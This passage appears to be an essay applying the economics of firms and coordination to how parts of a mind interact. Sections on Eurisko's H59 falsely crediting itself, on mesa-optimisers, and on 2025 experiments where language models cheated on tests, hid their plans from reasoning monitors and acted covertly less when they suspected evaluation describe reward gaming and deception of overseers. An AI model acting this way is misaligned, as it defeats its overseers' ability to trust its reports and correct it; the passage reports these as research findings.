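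Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, showed that systems with this kind of matrix behave this way in general. Over a short period, each part changes almost as if the others did not exist. Over a long period, the parts affect one another, but only through a summary of each part's state. In the building, the summary is a room's average temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough after the first few hours.

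The approximation is more accurate when the links between the parts are weaker. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) derives the approximation's accuracy from the strongest of these links and from properties of the parts themselves. If the weak links in the example rise from 0.01 to 0.5, the difference between the rooms fades nearly as fast as the differences within each room, so there is no long period in which one thermometer per room would be enough.

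The result matters for a simple arbiter, which has to work from summaries. In a nearly decomposable mind, an arbiter that received a single signal from each part would lose little information about slow changes, such as growing hunger. But those signals would be a poor guide to anything that happened before the parts had settled.

### Boxes without a boss

Simon called parts within parts a "hierarchy", but "nesting" is a clearer name, because "hierarchy" usually refers to bosses and subordinates. Simon knew this and called that arrangement a "formal hierarchy". In his broader sense, a book is a hierarchy because its chapters contain sections and its sections contain paragraphs, even though the chapters have no authority over the paragraphs. In a commentary he wrote with Mie Augier in 2000, he again explained that the term does not refer to power or authority, and compared such systems to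 a set of Chinese boxes. Athenarium's *Stacking dolls, hierarchies, and complex systems* quotes the passage.

Parts can be nested inside larger parts without any of them being in command. Hora's watch has units inside units, and none of them directs the rest. The cubicles reach a common temperature without a thermostat. Nesting can also remain after command ends. In Simon's example, Alexander the Great's empire broke up at his death into some of the large pieces that had composed it.

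Finding modules within modules in a mind is not evidence of an arbiter. Nesting and an arbiter are easy to confuse because companies usually have both, with teams inside departments and department heads who report to someone above. But a model can include one without the other. *Bridging contested terrain* (Dosi, Levinthal and Marengo, 2003) compared organisations that divided a problem more or less finely and then, as an extension, gave some parts the power to stop changes in others. One can add or remove this power without moving any boundary.

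### Where trade is cheap

Nesting does help show where a market could exist. Coase and Williamson mostly took the stages of production as given and asked whether one company should own two neighbouring stages. In *Where do transactions come from?*, Baldwin (2007) examined the individual tasks and everything that passes between them. Most of these transfers are not transactions, which require the two sides to define what changes hands, count or measure it, and pay for it. Baldwin calls the costs of this work mundane transaction costs, to distinguish them from the costs of opportunism that concerned Williamson.

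Her example is a medieval smithy that supplies a kitchen. Five people work in each, and each person passes materials, energy or information to the other four, which makes twenty links in each place. Only a finished pot hook passes between the smithy and the kitchen. A cook can recognise a pot hook, count it and judge what it is worth. If two smiths tried to trade while forging it, they would have to agree on the value of every hammer blow. Trade is therefore cheapest at the boundaries between modules, where there are few links between tasks.

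Baldwin calls the dense regions transaction-free zones, and describes a company as one such zone surrounded by transactions. She argues that the zones need no central planner to coordinate them, though one may be useful inside a zone. Applied to a mind, this would suggest looking for direction inside the modules rather than above them, where most people would expect an arbiter. But her argument relies on companies that own property and close if they cannot cover their costs, and the parts of a mind do neither.

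More passes across some boundaries than across the one between the smithy and the kitchen. A company that designs disk drives and one that designs laptops have to exchange questions and proposals throughout the work, because a change in one design affects the other. Baldwin counts this interdependence as a form of asset specificity, which exposes both companies to hold-up. This suggests that researchers could also estimate the specificity between two parts of a mind by measuring how much passes between them while they work.

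Boundaries can also move. In the 1960s IBM designed its System/360 computers as a core and about 25 modules, partly to simplify its own product lines. Other firms soon began selling disk drives that fitted the new connections. Learning might similarly create a new boundary in a mind.

A thin boundary makes trade possible but does not cause it. Baldwin cites a 2006 study of notebook computers by Glenn Hoetker, who found that companies with more modular products changed suppliers more often but did not outsource more. *The Architecture of Complexity* and Baldwin's theory can therefore help locate a possible transaction, but they do not establish whether it will take place on a market.

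### Reaching for a cup while talking

Suppose someone telling a story reaches for a cup of coffee. The movements of her eyes, arm and fingers depend on one another from moment to moment, and so do her breath, tongue and choice of words. The two groups need little coordination with each other during the reach. If a friend nudges the cup, near-decomposability predicts that her arm and fingers will adjust at once while her sentence carries on. Over an hour, the two activities would affect each other more broadly, for example if a long story tired her and made her clumsy.

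It would make little sense for the arm and the fingers to bargain while picking up a cup. They would have to define and measure dozens of tiny corrections and agree on compensation for each, and the cup would fall before they finished. Talking and reaching need much less coordination, so a signal that the mouth is free may be enough.

Sight is harder to place, because the speaker uses it both to find the cup and to watch her listener's face. Simon found a similar exception in economies. Most industries have strong links to only a few others, but household consumption has strong links to nearly all of them, so he had to treat it separately.

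The cup then reaches her lips, and she can either finish the sentence or take a sip, because talking and drinking need the same mouth. A fixed rule, an arbiter, or give and take between the two activities could settle which she does. A complete map of the connections within each group would show that talking and reaching are separate modules, but not which of these methods she uses.

### Problems that do not divide

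The examples so far have been tasks that divide well. Simon's clearest case is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who tries combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he can solve the dials one at a time in about 500 attempts.

But in many problems the best setting of one dial depends on the others. Marengo and Dosi, in *Division of Labor, Organizational Coordination and Market Mechanisms in Collective Problem-Solving*, modelled each such problem as a row of switches with a ranking of every combination of their positions. An organisation divides the switches into blocks, changes one block at a time, and keeps a change if the new combination ranks no lower than the old one.

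In their example with three switches, the best position is 100 and the second best is 010. Getting from 010 to 100 requires changing the first two switches together, because changing either one alone makes matters worse. An organisation that treats each switch separately gets stuck at 010, where it always ends up from three of the eight possible starting positions. If it puts the first two switches in one block, it can reach the best position from anywhere. A problem can't be divided at all if its best and second-best positions differ in every switch, because the only way to get from one to the other is to change all the switches together.

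Marengo and Dosi found that when each switch depended on even a few others, problems with twelve switches usually could not be divided perfectly into blocks much smaller than the whole. An organisation can still divide such a problem, and solve it faster, if it accepts a good solution instead of the best one. In one simulation, a search that changed one switch at a time was compared with a search that could change all twelve together. The first was well ahead for 180 steps but then stayed stuck, while the second slowly improved and found the best solution after more than 3,000 steps.

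If evolution or learning rewards early progress in this way, a mind could end up with finer divisions than its tasks call for. The divisions might also be in the wrong places, because in this model finding the best division is harder than solving the problem. A boundary in a mind would then be weak evidence that the tasks on either side of it are independent.

Frequent interruptions favour Hora's small units, because he loses less work. Repeated changes to the ranking had the opposite effect in Marengo and Dosi's switch model, where larger blocks took over even in problems that divided perfectly. Such a change often leaves an organisation in a very bad position, and an organisation that can change many switches together has a better chance of a large improvement. This resembles Barnard's argument for managers who change several things at once, but a large block in the model is only a set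 of switches that can change together, and it doesn't need a boss.

Marengo and Dosi also question the theory's usual starting point, Williamson's supposition that markets came first. They observe that most industries begin with firms that do nearly everything themselves and split up later. A mind might develop the same way, with parts that separate out of a whole. Those parts would then never have been independent traders who agreed to merge.

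### Do observers invent the modules?

People may also find modules because modules are easy to describe. Someone who draws a face usually begins with the outline, adds the eyes and mouth, and then fills in the lashes and lips. This method tends to leave out relations between details of different features, such as the distance from an eyelid to the corner of the mouth. Scientists could describe a mind in the same way. Simon conceded that if there are important complex systems without nested parts, we might fail to notice or understand them.

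He replied that evolution gives an independent reason to expect nesting, since the watchmaker argument doesn't depend on how anyone describes the watch. He called this "at least half the truth" and declined to settle the rest. The reply is reasonable, but it only makes nesting likely in general. It cannot show that the particular modules someone has drawn in a mind are real.

The Simon–Ando result offers a better test, because a wrong grouping leads to false predictions. Suppose an observer of the four cubicles groups A1 with B1 and A2 with B2. If that grouping were right, the members of each pair would have nearly the same temperature after two hours, but they are 11 degrees apart. In a mind, one could disturb an element and time how quickly the effect reaches the others. If the supposed modules are real, the effect should spread quickly within the element's module and slowly beyond it.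 Anatomical maps of the brain can suggest groupings to try, and researchers can check the method on evolved and trained networks, where every connection is known.

The test is less useful for showing that a mind has no modules at all, the possibility that worried Simon. Twelve elements can be grouped in more than four million ways, so nobody could try every grouping of a brain's cells. If every grouping that researchers tried failed the test, the mind might have no modules, or they might have missed the right grouping.

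## Can a part of a mind be opportunistic?

Even if researchers found the right boundaries between a mind's parts, those parts might always deal honestly with one another. Much of Williamson's theory would then not apply to them. Williamson argued in *Opportunism and its Critics* (1993) that most complex contracts and most hierarchies would vanish if nobody were opportunistic, because honest partners would settle any gap in a contract fairly.

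### Slips, self-interest and guile

People also let each other down without scheming. Simon spoke of "frailty of motive", which Williamson, in his Nobel lecture, took to mean the occasional lapses of people who usually keep their word. He regarded these lapses as ordinary friction, whereas opportunism is strategic. In the 1993 article he had treated frailty of motive and opportunism as the same thing, but the later distinction is more useful for minds, because brains constantly make mistakes that involve no strategy, such as forgetting a name.

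*Does Transaction Cost Economics Need Opportunism?* (Organizations and Markets, 2006) quotes another distinction, from a 1985 book by Williamson. A party that is merely self-interested bargains hard, but it answers truthfully when asked about its position and keeps its agreements. An opportunist gives incomplete or distorted information. A shop assistant who asks for a rise by mentioning a real offer from a rival shop is merely self-interested, but he is opportunistic if he invents the offer. Similarly, a strong hunger signal is merely self-interested if the body is short of food. It would be closer to opportunism if the signal exaggerated the need whenever this gave hunger more control of the legs.

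### What a part would need

The assistant lies because a rise is good for him and bad for the shop. If their interests were identical, he would gain nothing by misleading the shopkeeper. He gets away with it because the shopkeeper can't tell whether the offer exists. He would stop if the shopkeeper started phoning the rival shop.

An opportunistic part of a mind would need an objective that diverges from that of the whole, information that the rest of the mind lacks, and behaviour that depends on how it is monitored or rewarded. A fuel gauge stuck at half full misleads the driver, but it is not opportunistic, because it reads the same whether or not anyone checks the tank. To test for opportunism in a brain or a network, a researcher could therefore vary how closely a part's signals are checked, or how much the part gains from them, and see whether the signals change.

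Selection or learning could give a part of a mind all three properties without giving it any model of the other parts, although Williamson's 1985 definition of opportunism mentions "calculated efforts to mislead", which suggests that the part must also have such a model. A harmless hoverfly, for example, has a wasp's stripes because birds spared the ancestors that had them, and the fly knows nothing about birds. If birds learned to spot the difference, the stripes would probably change over many generations.

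A part would be much harder to control if it could model the other parts. A trick produced by selection works in circumstances like those that produced it, so a fixed rule may be enough to stop it. But a part that could work out what an arbiter knows might find a gap in any rule, including a gap that had never come up before.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who pictures agents as coalitions of subagents, makes the stronger assumption. He supposes that subagents have situational awareness, meaning they know something about what they are and what is happening to them. He does so partly because people's inner conflicts are hard to describe without it. He calls the idea speculative, since researchers were still debating whether even whole AI systems had such awareness. He finds it plausible for high-level subagents, such as one corresponding to a broad worldview, and less plausible the lower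 the level.

### Brain systems that compete for resources

*Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2014) models parts that are unaware of one another but could still gain by exaggerating their needs. In the model, a person makes a simple movement, such as lifting an object, while doing two mental tasks, such as following speech and recognising a face. A separate brain system handles each of the three tasks. A coordinator divides a fixed supply of processing resources among the systems to maximise their total performance, but the supply is always too small to meet all their needs. The coordinator has information about what the movement needs, but only the system handling each mental task has information about what that task needs. A system performs worse if it gets too little, but it can discard any surplus without performing worse.

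The economists consider a simple case where the loss on each task is the square of its shortfall. For example, suppose that there are 30 units to share, that the movement alone could use all 30, and that each mental task is equally likely to need any amount from 0 to 30. Today both mental tasks need 12. A coordinator that knew this would leave each of the three systems 8 units short, because spreading the shortfall evenly minimizes the total loss. The mental tasks would get 4 units each and the movement 22, for a loss of 3 × 64, or 192.

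Now suppose the coordinator doesn't know the needs and applies the same rule to whatever the systems report. If the first mental system reports 24 instead of 12, the apparent shortfall rises to 12 units each. The first system then gets the 12 units it needs, the second gets nothing, and the movement gets 18. The total loss rises to 288. Because the rule gives every system less than it reports, any system with an unmet need gains by reporting more.

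Alonso and his co-authors show that the best rule caps each mental system at a level that depends only on what the other system reports. In this example, the cap is (30 − 2 × the other system's need)/3, which falls from 10 units when the other system needs nothing to 6 units when it needs 6. For any greater need, the cap stays at 6.

| Needs reported by the two mental systems | First gets | Second gets | Movement gets |
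|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | 4 | 3 | 23 |
| 12 and 3 | 8 | 3 | 19 |
| 12 and 12 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 24 and 12 | 6 | 6 | 18 |

A system can't raise its own cap, so exaggerating its need brings it either nothing or a surplus that it can't use, and understating its need can only reduce what it gets. It therefore does best to report its need honestly, whatever the other system does. The cap does lead to some waste. When both tasks need 12, the loss is 216, compared with 192 under full knowledge. Alonso and colleagues calculate that, in this case, the cap rule performs on average about 20 per cent worse than full knowledge, whereas a rule that gives one system first call on the resources performs about 60 per cent worse.

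This can work without messages from the systems. The coordinator can supply each of them at a steady rate, and each uses what arrives until it has enough. When one stops, the coordinator redirects its share to the others. A system needs to register only whether one more unit would be useful.

The evidence supports the model's assumption of private information better than its assumption of selfishness. Neurons in one system often detect a stimulus before the rest of the brain has any information about it, and connections between systems are sparse, so private information is plausible. The case for selfishness is that neurons respond only to the features they are tuned to and keep firing until the task is done. But a system that does this isn't exaggerating its needs. To exploit the naive rule, it would have to use resources it didn't need, and the studies the economists review don't show neurons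 doing so. The cap may therefore guard against a kind of cheating that doesn't occur in the brain.

The economists also point to what happens when a hard task becomes easy and an easy one becomes hard. For a short time, activity lingers in the system that used to be busy, and people are slower and make more mistakes on the newly hard task. In the model, this happens because the coordinator expects recent needs to continue. Alonso and his co-authors argue that the pattern would not appear if the systems had a common goal. But even if the systems shared the coordinator's goal, it would still have to guess from past experience if they had no way to tell it what they needed. The delay is evidence that the coordinator lacks information, but it doesn't show whether the systems would mislead it.

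Merging the two mental systems would end the conflict between them, but they would still compete with the movement. The merged system would have information about both needs and would divide its share as the coordinator would wish, but it would use everything it received, even at the movement's expense. In the model, merging is therefore better when the mental tasks matter little compared with the movement, and separate systems are better when the mental tasks matter a lot. In an earlier model, presented in *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization*, Brocas and Carrillo assumed that brain systems differ both in the information they have and in how far ahead they look.

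### Genes with different relatives

Alonso and his co-authors had to assume that their systems' objectives diverge. The biologist David Haig has described parts of one body whose interests diverge for a known reason. Most genes work the same way whichever parent they came from. A few, called imprinted genes, carry a chemical mark that depends on the parent of origin, and usually only one parent's copy is active.

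Haig argues that a young animal's maternal and paternal gene copies differ in how likely its later siblings are to share them. A later child of the same mother has a ½ chance of carrying any given maternal copy. It can share a paternal copy only if it also has the same father, so the chance is *q*/2, where *q* is the probability that it does. Suppose *q* is ½, and that by taking extra milk the animal gains 4 units and a later sibling loses 10. The expected loss is 10 × ½ = 5 for a maternal copy, which is more than the gain, but only 10 × ¼ = 2.5 for a paternal copy, which is less. Selection therefore favours paternal copies that make the animal demand more and maternal copies that make it demand less, although both are in every cell of the same body.

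In mice, the active copy of a gene for a growth factor comes from the father, and pups with a broken paternal copy are born at about 60 per cent of normal weight. Another gene, whose active copy comes from the mother, makes a protein that removes the growth factor. Behaviour can show a similar pattern. Babies with Prader–Willi syndrome lack working paternal copies of several genes and suck so weakly that many need tube feeding, as Haig's argument would predict. Later in childhood, though, the same children become insatiably hungry. Haig has suggested that a child who eats other food takes less from its mother, so paternal genes would no longer favour a larger appetite. This is possible, but he had to add it to explain a symptom doctors already knew about.

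Genes help to build a mind's drives, but they are not subagents in it. An "interest" here means what selection has favoured, and neither copy can predict what the other will do. The counter-measures evolve over generations, as the hoverfly's stripes do. It is also hard to say what the father's copy conceals, because both genes act on the same growth factor.

### The heuristic that took the credit

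An apparent fraud can develop inside a computer program in a few hours and leave a record. *EURISKO*, a 1983 paper by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, describes one. The program Eurisko searched for new ideas in several fields by following heuristics, or rules of thumb, and could invent new ones. It designed the fleets that won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and 1982. Each heuristic had a score from 0 to 1,000, called its Worth, which reflected how useful it had been. Other things being equal, Eurisko gave priority to heuristics with higher scores.

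One of the first heuristics that Eurisko invented, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but couldn't see what it was doing so well. They monitored it and found that whenever the program made a promising new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

This was a mind-like system with strong incentives in Williamson's sense, because a part's own record decided how much control it got in future. In such a system, a part can gain more control if it forges its record. H59 did not have a goal as a drive does, but the scoring system rewarded whatever raised a score, which differed from what Lenat wanted. The scoring system also had no information about what had really contributed to each discovery.

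But H59 behaved the same way while people were watching, which is how they caught it. Another of Eurisko's heuristics makes it even harder to credit the program's parts with cunning. Its rule was to delete all machine-invented heuristics because they were terrible. It was one of the first to be deleted, though a heuristic with any model of its own position would have made an exception for itself.

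Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent because the heuristics could modify the program's code, including any safeguards written there. He finally protected a small part of the code from all the heuristics. His account is a brief anecdote about one program, and he doesn't say how often such heuristics arose. It does show that a part can benefit from a false record even if it can't plan a lie.

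### Subgoals in trained networks

Evan Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that training might produce a network that searches for ways to reach a goal, and that this goal might differ from the one it was trained for. They called such a network a mesa-optimiser. It might behave well during training to keep its own goal, but only if it cared about what happened after its next adjustment, had some model of the training process, and expected the threat of adjustment to end. These requirements, which include a model of the other party, are much stricter than any that H59 met.

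Experiments in 2025 found some of this behaviour in language models. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model that learned to pass programming tests without doing the work, and a second model could detect the cheating by reading the first one's written reasoning. When the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed the cheating, the model often kept cheating but stopped writing down its plan. Its behaviour responded to monitoring, but training may simply have removed the telltale sentences, as birds removed the flies that looked less like wasps. Bronson Schoen and colleagues found better evidence that a model can represent the party watching it. The models they tested took fewer covert actions when their reasoning mentioned that someone might be evaluating them, and altering that reasoning changed how often they acted covertly.

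In both experiments, however, a whole model misled the people who trained or tested it. Neither team looked for one part of a network that misled the rest, so the results show that training can produce the necessary abilities, but not that a subagent has them.

### Why the parts might be honest

The parts of a mind, such as hunger, can't outlive the animal, so they all have a stake in its survival. A shared stake doesn't guarantee honesty. Employees of a struggling company still pad their expenses when each keeps the money and bears only a small share of the loss. But most parts of a mind have no such private gain. Unless a part gains something for itself, such as more control in future or copies of a gene in other bodies, nothing offsets its share of the loss.

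The parts of a brain also share a genome. If a genetic variant made one brain system exaggerate in a way that harmed the animal, the animal would tend to leave fewer offspring, and the variant would become rarer. Alonso and his co-authors answer this objection by arguing that cooperation would need more wiring. Each system would have to signal its needs to the centre, or weigh them against the needs of every other system, and neural connections use a lot of resources. They also cite models in which selection for the good of the whole still produces parts with conflicting aims. But they regard it as an open question whether evolution would make brain systems selfish, cooperative or something in between.

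Artificial networks usually learn from one shared signal. Training measures the error of the whole network and adjusts each connection to reduce it, so no part has its own score to inflate. Each heuristic in Eurisko did have its own score, and Chai's proposed AI system, in which modules compete for computing resources, would bring back separate scores and a reason to falsify the record. A researcher looking for opportunism inside a mind should therefore look first at how the mind assigns credit for success. A shared signal can still reward the wrong thing, but then the whole network would diverge from what its designers wanted, and its parts would not necessarily diverge from one another.

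Finally, most parts of a mind are probably too simple for guile. This is a good reason to doubt that they deceive strategically, but a simple part can still exploit the way it is rated, as H59 did when it reached the top of Eurisko's scale despite being only a rule.

### Which conditions each case meets

| Case | An objective of its own | Information the rest lacks | Responds to monitoring or reward | Models the others |
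|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain systems that share resources | Assumed | Plausible from anatomy | Assumed, not observed | Not needed |
| Imprinted genes | Yes, through different relatives | Unclear | Only over generations | No |
| Eurisko's H59 | Only in that its score rewarded false credit | Yes, until Lenat looked | No, it acted the same when watched | No |
| Language models and their trainers | Yes, in some experiments | Yes, in part | Yes | To some extent |

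The language models come closest to Williamson's opportunist, but they are whole systems dealing with outsiders. Among actual parts, H59 is the clearest case of false reporting and the imprinted genes are the clearest case of divergent interests, but neither is strategic.

The remedies in these cases also differ from those Williamson studied in business. A cap removes the gain from exaggeration, a maternal gene counteracts a paternal one, and Lenat's protected code puts the scores out of reach. These are standing rules or counterweights, and none requires an authority to judge new cases as they arise. Such an authority would be worth having if a part could find the gaps in a fixed rule, but none of these parts can.

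## Would parts that never cheat still need central direction?

The parts of a mind might need central direction even if none of them ever exaggerates or conceals anything, for the same reason that it helps two people carrying a wardrobe down a staircase if one of them calls the turns. They want the same thing and have no reason to mislead each other, but each sees only one end of the wardrobe, and the right step for one depends on what the other does at the same moment.

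### Firms without cheats

Some economists have explained firms without relying on opportunism. Conner and Prahalad (1996), in *A Resource-Based Theory of the Firm*, argued that people use different knowledge in their work depending on whether they cooperate inside a firm or through market contracts. Suppose a boatbuilder and a carpenter honestly disagree about which joint will survive a storm. If the carpenter is an independent contractor, the boatbuilder has to persuade him, which may mean teaching him much of what she has learned in twenty years. If he is her employee, she can tell him which joint to cut. She then doesn't have to teach him, but his knowledge is wasted whenever he is right.

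Bruce Kogut and Udo Zander argued in the same year that the members of a firm share an identity, which makes it easier for them to coordinate and learn from one another. This is a better explanation of why people might work in a lasting group than of why the group has a boss. People who share a vocabulary and habits may need less direction. In 2004 Geoffrey Hodgson added that honest people also misunderstand each other and draw different conclusions from the same facts, so disputes would continue even if nobody were opportunistic.

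Williamson's 1993 argument that honest partners would settle any gap in a contract fairly is one reply to all of them. The carpenter could stay independent and promise to follow the boatbuilder's judgement about joints, which is a good reason to doubt that the boatbuilder needs to employ him. But he would still be taking direction. Who owns the business hardly matters in a theory of minds, though it matters a great deal in a theory of companies. For minds, the open question is whether honest parts need a coordinator.

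### Prices and quotas

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman asked how a central office should guide a producer whose costs it is unsure of. The office wants the largest surplus of benefits over costs for the whole organisation. It can set a quota, or set a price per unit and let the producer choose the most profitable output. The producer pursues profit, but the office uses the price only to tell it how much a unit is worth. Weitzman acknowledged that producers might distort information during planning under either method, but his comparison begins after that stage, so it leaves out cheating.

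If the office knew all the costs and benefits, the right price and the right quota would lead to the same output. They differ when costs turn out higher or lower than expected and the office can't revise its instructions at once. Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price over a quota is approximately

Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) / (2 × C″²)

Δ is the average gain from using a price instead of a quota. σ² is the variance of marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), which measures how far the office's estimate is likely to be wrong. As output grows, marginal cost rises at the rate C″, and marginal benefit (the value of one more unit) changes at the rate B″. B″ is negative because each extra unit is worth less than the last. The price is therefore better if marginal benefit falls more slowly than marginal cost rises, and the quota is better if it falls faster.

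Suppose a workshop makes bearings, and the office expects 100 a day to be the best output. At that level, marginal benefit and expected marginal cost are both $50. Each extra bearing raises marginal cost by $1, so C″ is 1. Each day, marginal cost is equally likely to be $10 higher or $10 lower than expected, so σ² is 100. With a quota, the workshop makes 100 bearings every day, while with a price of $50 it makes 90 when costs are high and 110 when they are low.

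The table shows what happens on a day when costs are high.

| | Steep marginal benefit (B″ = −4) | Flat marginal benefit (B″ = −0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost saved by making 90 instead of 100 | $550 | $550 |
| Benefit lost by making 90 instead of 100 | $700 | $512.50 |
| Advantage of the price | −$150 | $37.50 |
| Best output that day | 98 | 92 |

The advantage is the same on a day when costs are low, so these are also the values of Δ. With steep benefits, the quota misses the best output by two bearings and the price misses it by eight. With flat benefits, the two figures are swapped.

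### Why matching favours commands

Marginal benefit often falls steeply as output increases when one part's output has to match another's. Weitzman's example is a specialised ball bearing that a large organisation makes for its own machines and cannot quickly buy elsewhere. If the organisation makes too few, other materials and machines stand idle, and it loses far more than the value of the missing bearings. If it makes too many, it stores the surplus, so the last bearing it needs is worth much more than the first surplus one. Weitzman concluded that quotas are better signals than prices where production needs close coordination.

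The source of the disturbance matters too. Suppose one workshop makes left shoes, another makes right shoes, and each responds to a price. If leather becomes more expensive, both cut their output and the shoes still match. If only the left-shoe workshop has trouble with its machines, some right shoes will have no match. Letting the workshops trade quotas would not solve this, because an extra right shoe can't replace a left one. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* extends Weitzman's analysis to tradable quotas and finds that they are never the most efficient of the three methods when the goods are complements, as left and right shoes are.

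Prices do better when many producers make the same thing and their costs vary independently, because one producer's shortfall tends to cancel another's surplus. A price also shifts work to whoever can do it most cheaply that day. In the steep example, if *n* independent workshops share the work and the total cost curve stays the same, the price's advantage over the quota is 50 − 200/*n* dollars. The two are equally good with four workshops, and the price is $30 better with ten. But if the correlation between the workshops' costs is a quarter or more, the quota is better however many workshops there are.

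A mind could use both kinds of signal. When an animal looks for berries, one more berry is usually worth about as much as the last, so a general hunger signal could act as a price, and the animal's other systems could adjust how hard it searches in response. Grasping a cup is more like the bearings. The fingers will knock the cup over if they close too early and miss it if they close too late, so a precise command about timing would work better than a signal that grasping is valuable.

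This argument depends on delay. Weitzman noted that the choice would not matter if the centre could adjust its instructions continually and producers responded instantly. Vision takes roughly a tenth of a second or more to correct a reach, which is slow compared with closing a hand but fast compared with searching for food.

However, the formula can't show that a mind needs a centre, because in Weitzman's model a central office sets the price as well as the quota. It helps decide what kind of signal a centre should send, if there is one. Weitzman did think it significant that companies seldom rely on internal prices, though they are free to use them. Ford and General Motors had each tried such prices on a small scale about a decade earlier and gone back to ordinary planning. He conceded that this was not a strict test, since companies may exist because some work is hard to price.

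### Counting the messages

Sharing workers creates another need for coordination, even when any worker can do any job. Thomas Malone and Stephen Smith worked on this problem in *Modeling the Performance of Organizational Structures*. Malone's earlier paper, *A Formal Model of Organizational Structure and Its Use in Predicting Effects* (1986), set out rules for counting the messages needed to assign a job and report that it is done.

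Suppose a hospital has eight wards and eight porters, who move patients around the building. If each ward has its own porter, a job takes two messages, one to request it and one to report it done. If the wards share the porters without a scheduler, a job takes eighteen messages, because the ward asks all eight porters whether they are free, receives eight replies, assigns the job to one of them, and gets a report when it is done. If a central desk keeps track of the porters, a job takes four messages: ward to desk, desk to porter, porter back to desk, and desk back to ward.

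| Arrangement | Messages per job, 8 porters | Messages per job, 16 porters |
|---|---|---|
| Each ward has its own porter | 2 | 2 |
| A central desk assigns shared porters | 4 | 4 |
| Wards contact shared porters directly | 18 | 34 |

Giving each ward its own porter needs the fewest messages, but one porter can be idle while patients queue in another ward. If requests arrive at random, jobs average ten minutes and vary randomly as Malone assumes, and porters are busy 80 per cent of the time, a patient waits an average of 40 minutes for the ward's own porter. When all eight wards share the porters, the average wait is just under three minutes. Sharing cuts the wait equally with or without the desk, but using the desk takes fourteen fewer messages per job.

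Malone thought Williamson had overlooked this advantage of hierarchies, which exists even when no one is opportunistic. The advantage depends on how the market works. If a ward asked only two porters instead of eight, it would need six messages, only slightly more than with the desk. When Malone added the fixed cost of keeping a manager or broker, he could no longer show that central scheduling was cheaper than a market without a broker.

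The desk could also be a broker rather than a boss. In Malone's model, a broker who matches buyers with sellers needs the same four messages as a manager who assigns work to employees. The message count is therefore a reason to have a centre, but not to give it authority over anyone. Malone suggested that a general theory of coordination might one day cover neurons in a brain as well as people and computers. But one neural signal can reach many cells at once, so sending a request to eight parts of a brain might take little more signalling than sending it to one. The number of messages may matter less there than the number of connections, which a later section discusses.

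### When tasks share a representation

Jonathan Cohen, Sebastian Musslick and their colleagues have studied a similar trade-off in neural networks. A network learns representations, patterns of activity that stand for something, such as the colour red. Using the same representation for several tasks reduces how much the network has to learn, much as sharing porters saves their time. But an active representation can send signals to every task that uses it, including tasks the network is not meant to be performing.

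Suppose a person sees the word "green" printed in red ink. She has to say the colour of the ink aloud and, at the same time, press a key that matches the word. The first task links the ink to her voice, and the second links the word to her hand. But because she has learned to read aloud, another pathway links the word to her voice. When the word becomes active enough to guide her hand, it also pushes her towards saying "green". This interference involves no cheating, because neither task benefits from her mistake.

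Two tasks can therefore run together without interference only if they have separate inputs and outputs and no learned pathway links the input of one to the output of the other. This can greatly limit how many tasks a network can run at once. The table shows a network with ten inputs and ten outputs, divided into equal groups. Each task links one input to one output, and the network has learned every possible task within each group and none between groups.

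| Inputs and outputs per group | Tasks learned | Tasks that can run at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 5 |
| 5 | 50 | 2 |
| 10 | 100 | 1 |

Only one task in each group can run at a time, so a network that has learned all 100 tasks can perform only one at once. Other layouts sometimes do better. With 50 tasks, for instance, one could arrange the pathways so that a particular set of five runs together, but tasks in many other sets would still interfere with each other. In 2017 the mathematician Noga Alon, working with Musslick, Cohen and others, proved a limit that applies to every layout. They considered sets of tasks that share no inputs or outputs, and asked what fraction of any such set a network could always run together. The upper limit on this fraction falls as the average number of tasks per input and output rises.

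A network could avoid the problem by learning a separate representation for every task. To perform all 100 tasks, it would need 100 representations of its inputs instead of ten, and practising one task would not improve the others. In simulations from 2017, Musslick, Cohen and colleagues found that networks which shared more between tasks learned faster but were worse at performing several tasks at once. Feng, Cohen and colleagues had argued in 2014 that even modest sharing severely limits how many tasks can run together. They suggested that the human brain has favoured efficient representations over the ability to do many demanding things at once.

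This would explain why people find it hard to do two unfamiliar tasks at the same time even though the brain has billions of neurons, and why practice can help, if practice gradually separates the representations. In a 1976 study, Elizabeth Spelke, William Hirst and Ulric Neisser asked two students to read stories while writing down dictated words. After several weeks of practice, the students could do this while reading at their normal speed and with normal comprehension. Practice may have separated the representations, or the students may have learned to switch quickly between the tasks. We can't tell from their performance alone what changed in their brains.

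### When local adjustment is enough

Some tasks must take turns, but they don't necessarily need a central scheduler to assign the turns. On early radio networks, two computers that transmitted at once garbled each other's messages. Suppose that ten computers share a channel, time is divided into short slots, and each computer transmits in any slot with a probability of one in ten. The chance that exactly one transmits is 0.9⁹, or 39 per cent. The other 61 per cent of slots are wasted, even though no computer cheats. A scheduler could fill every slot if assigning turns took up no time on the channel.

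Now suppose that each computer can detect when the channel is busy, and whichever gets it first keeps it for 50 slots. The computers waste about 1.6 slots on average before one gets the channel, so about 97 per cent of the time is useful. A scheduler that needed two slots to assign each turn would manage only 96 per cent. Local adjustment therefore does as well as a scheduler when turns are long compared with the time needed to settle who goes next, and when each party can tell that the shared resource is in use.

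Hunger and fear may often meet both conditions, since each can control the legs for minutes at a time and whichever is active can suppress the other directly. The person with the coloured word has a harder problem. Each response takes only about a second, and the pathway from the word to her hand carries no signal that it is also disturbing her voice. A scheduler would need information about both tasks to help. Otherwise, the brain would have to learn from past mistakes not to run them together.

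Such a scheduler need not have goals of its own. In Cohen's models of the coloured-word task, units that represent the current task strengthen its pathway, so that its signal outweighs the competing one. These units exert control without any preference about which task runs.

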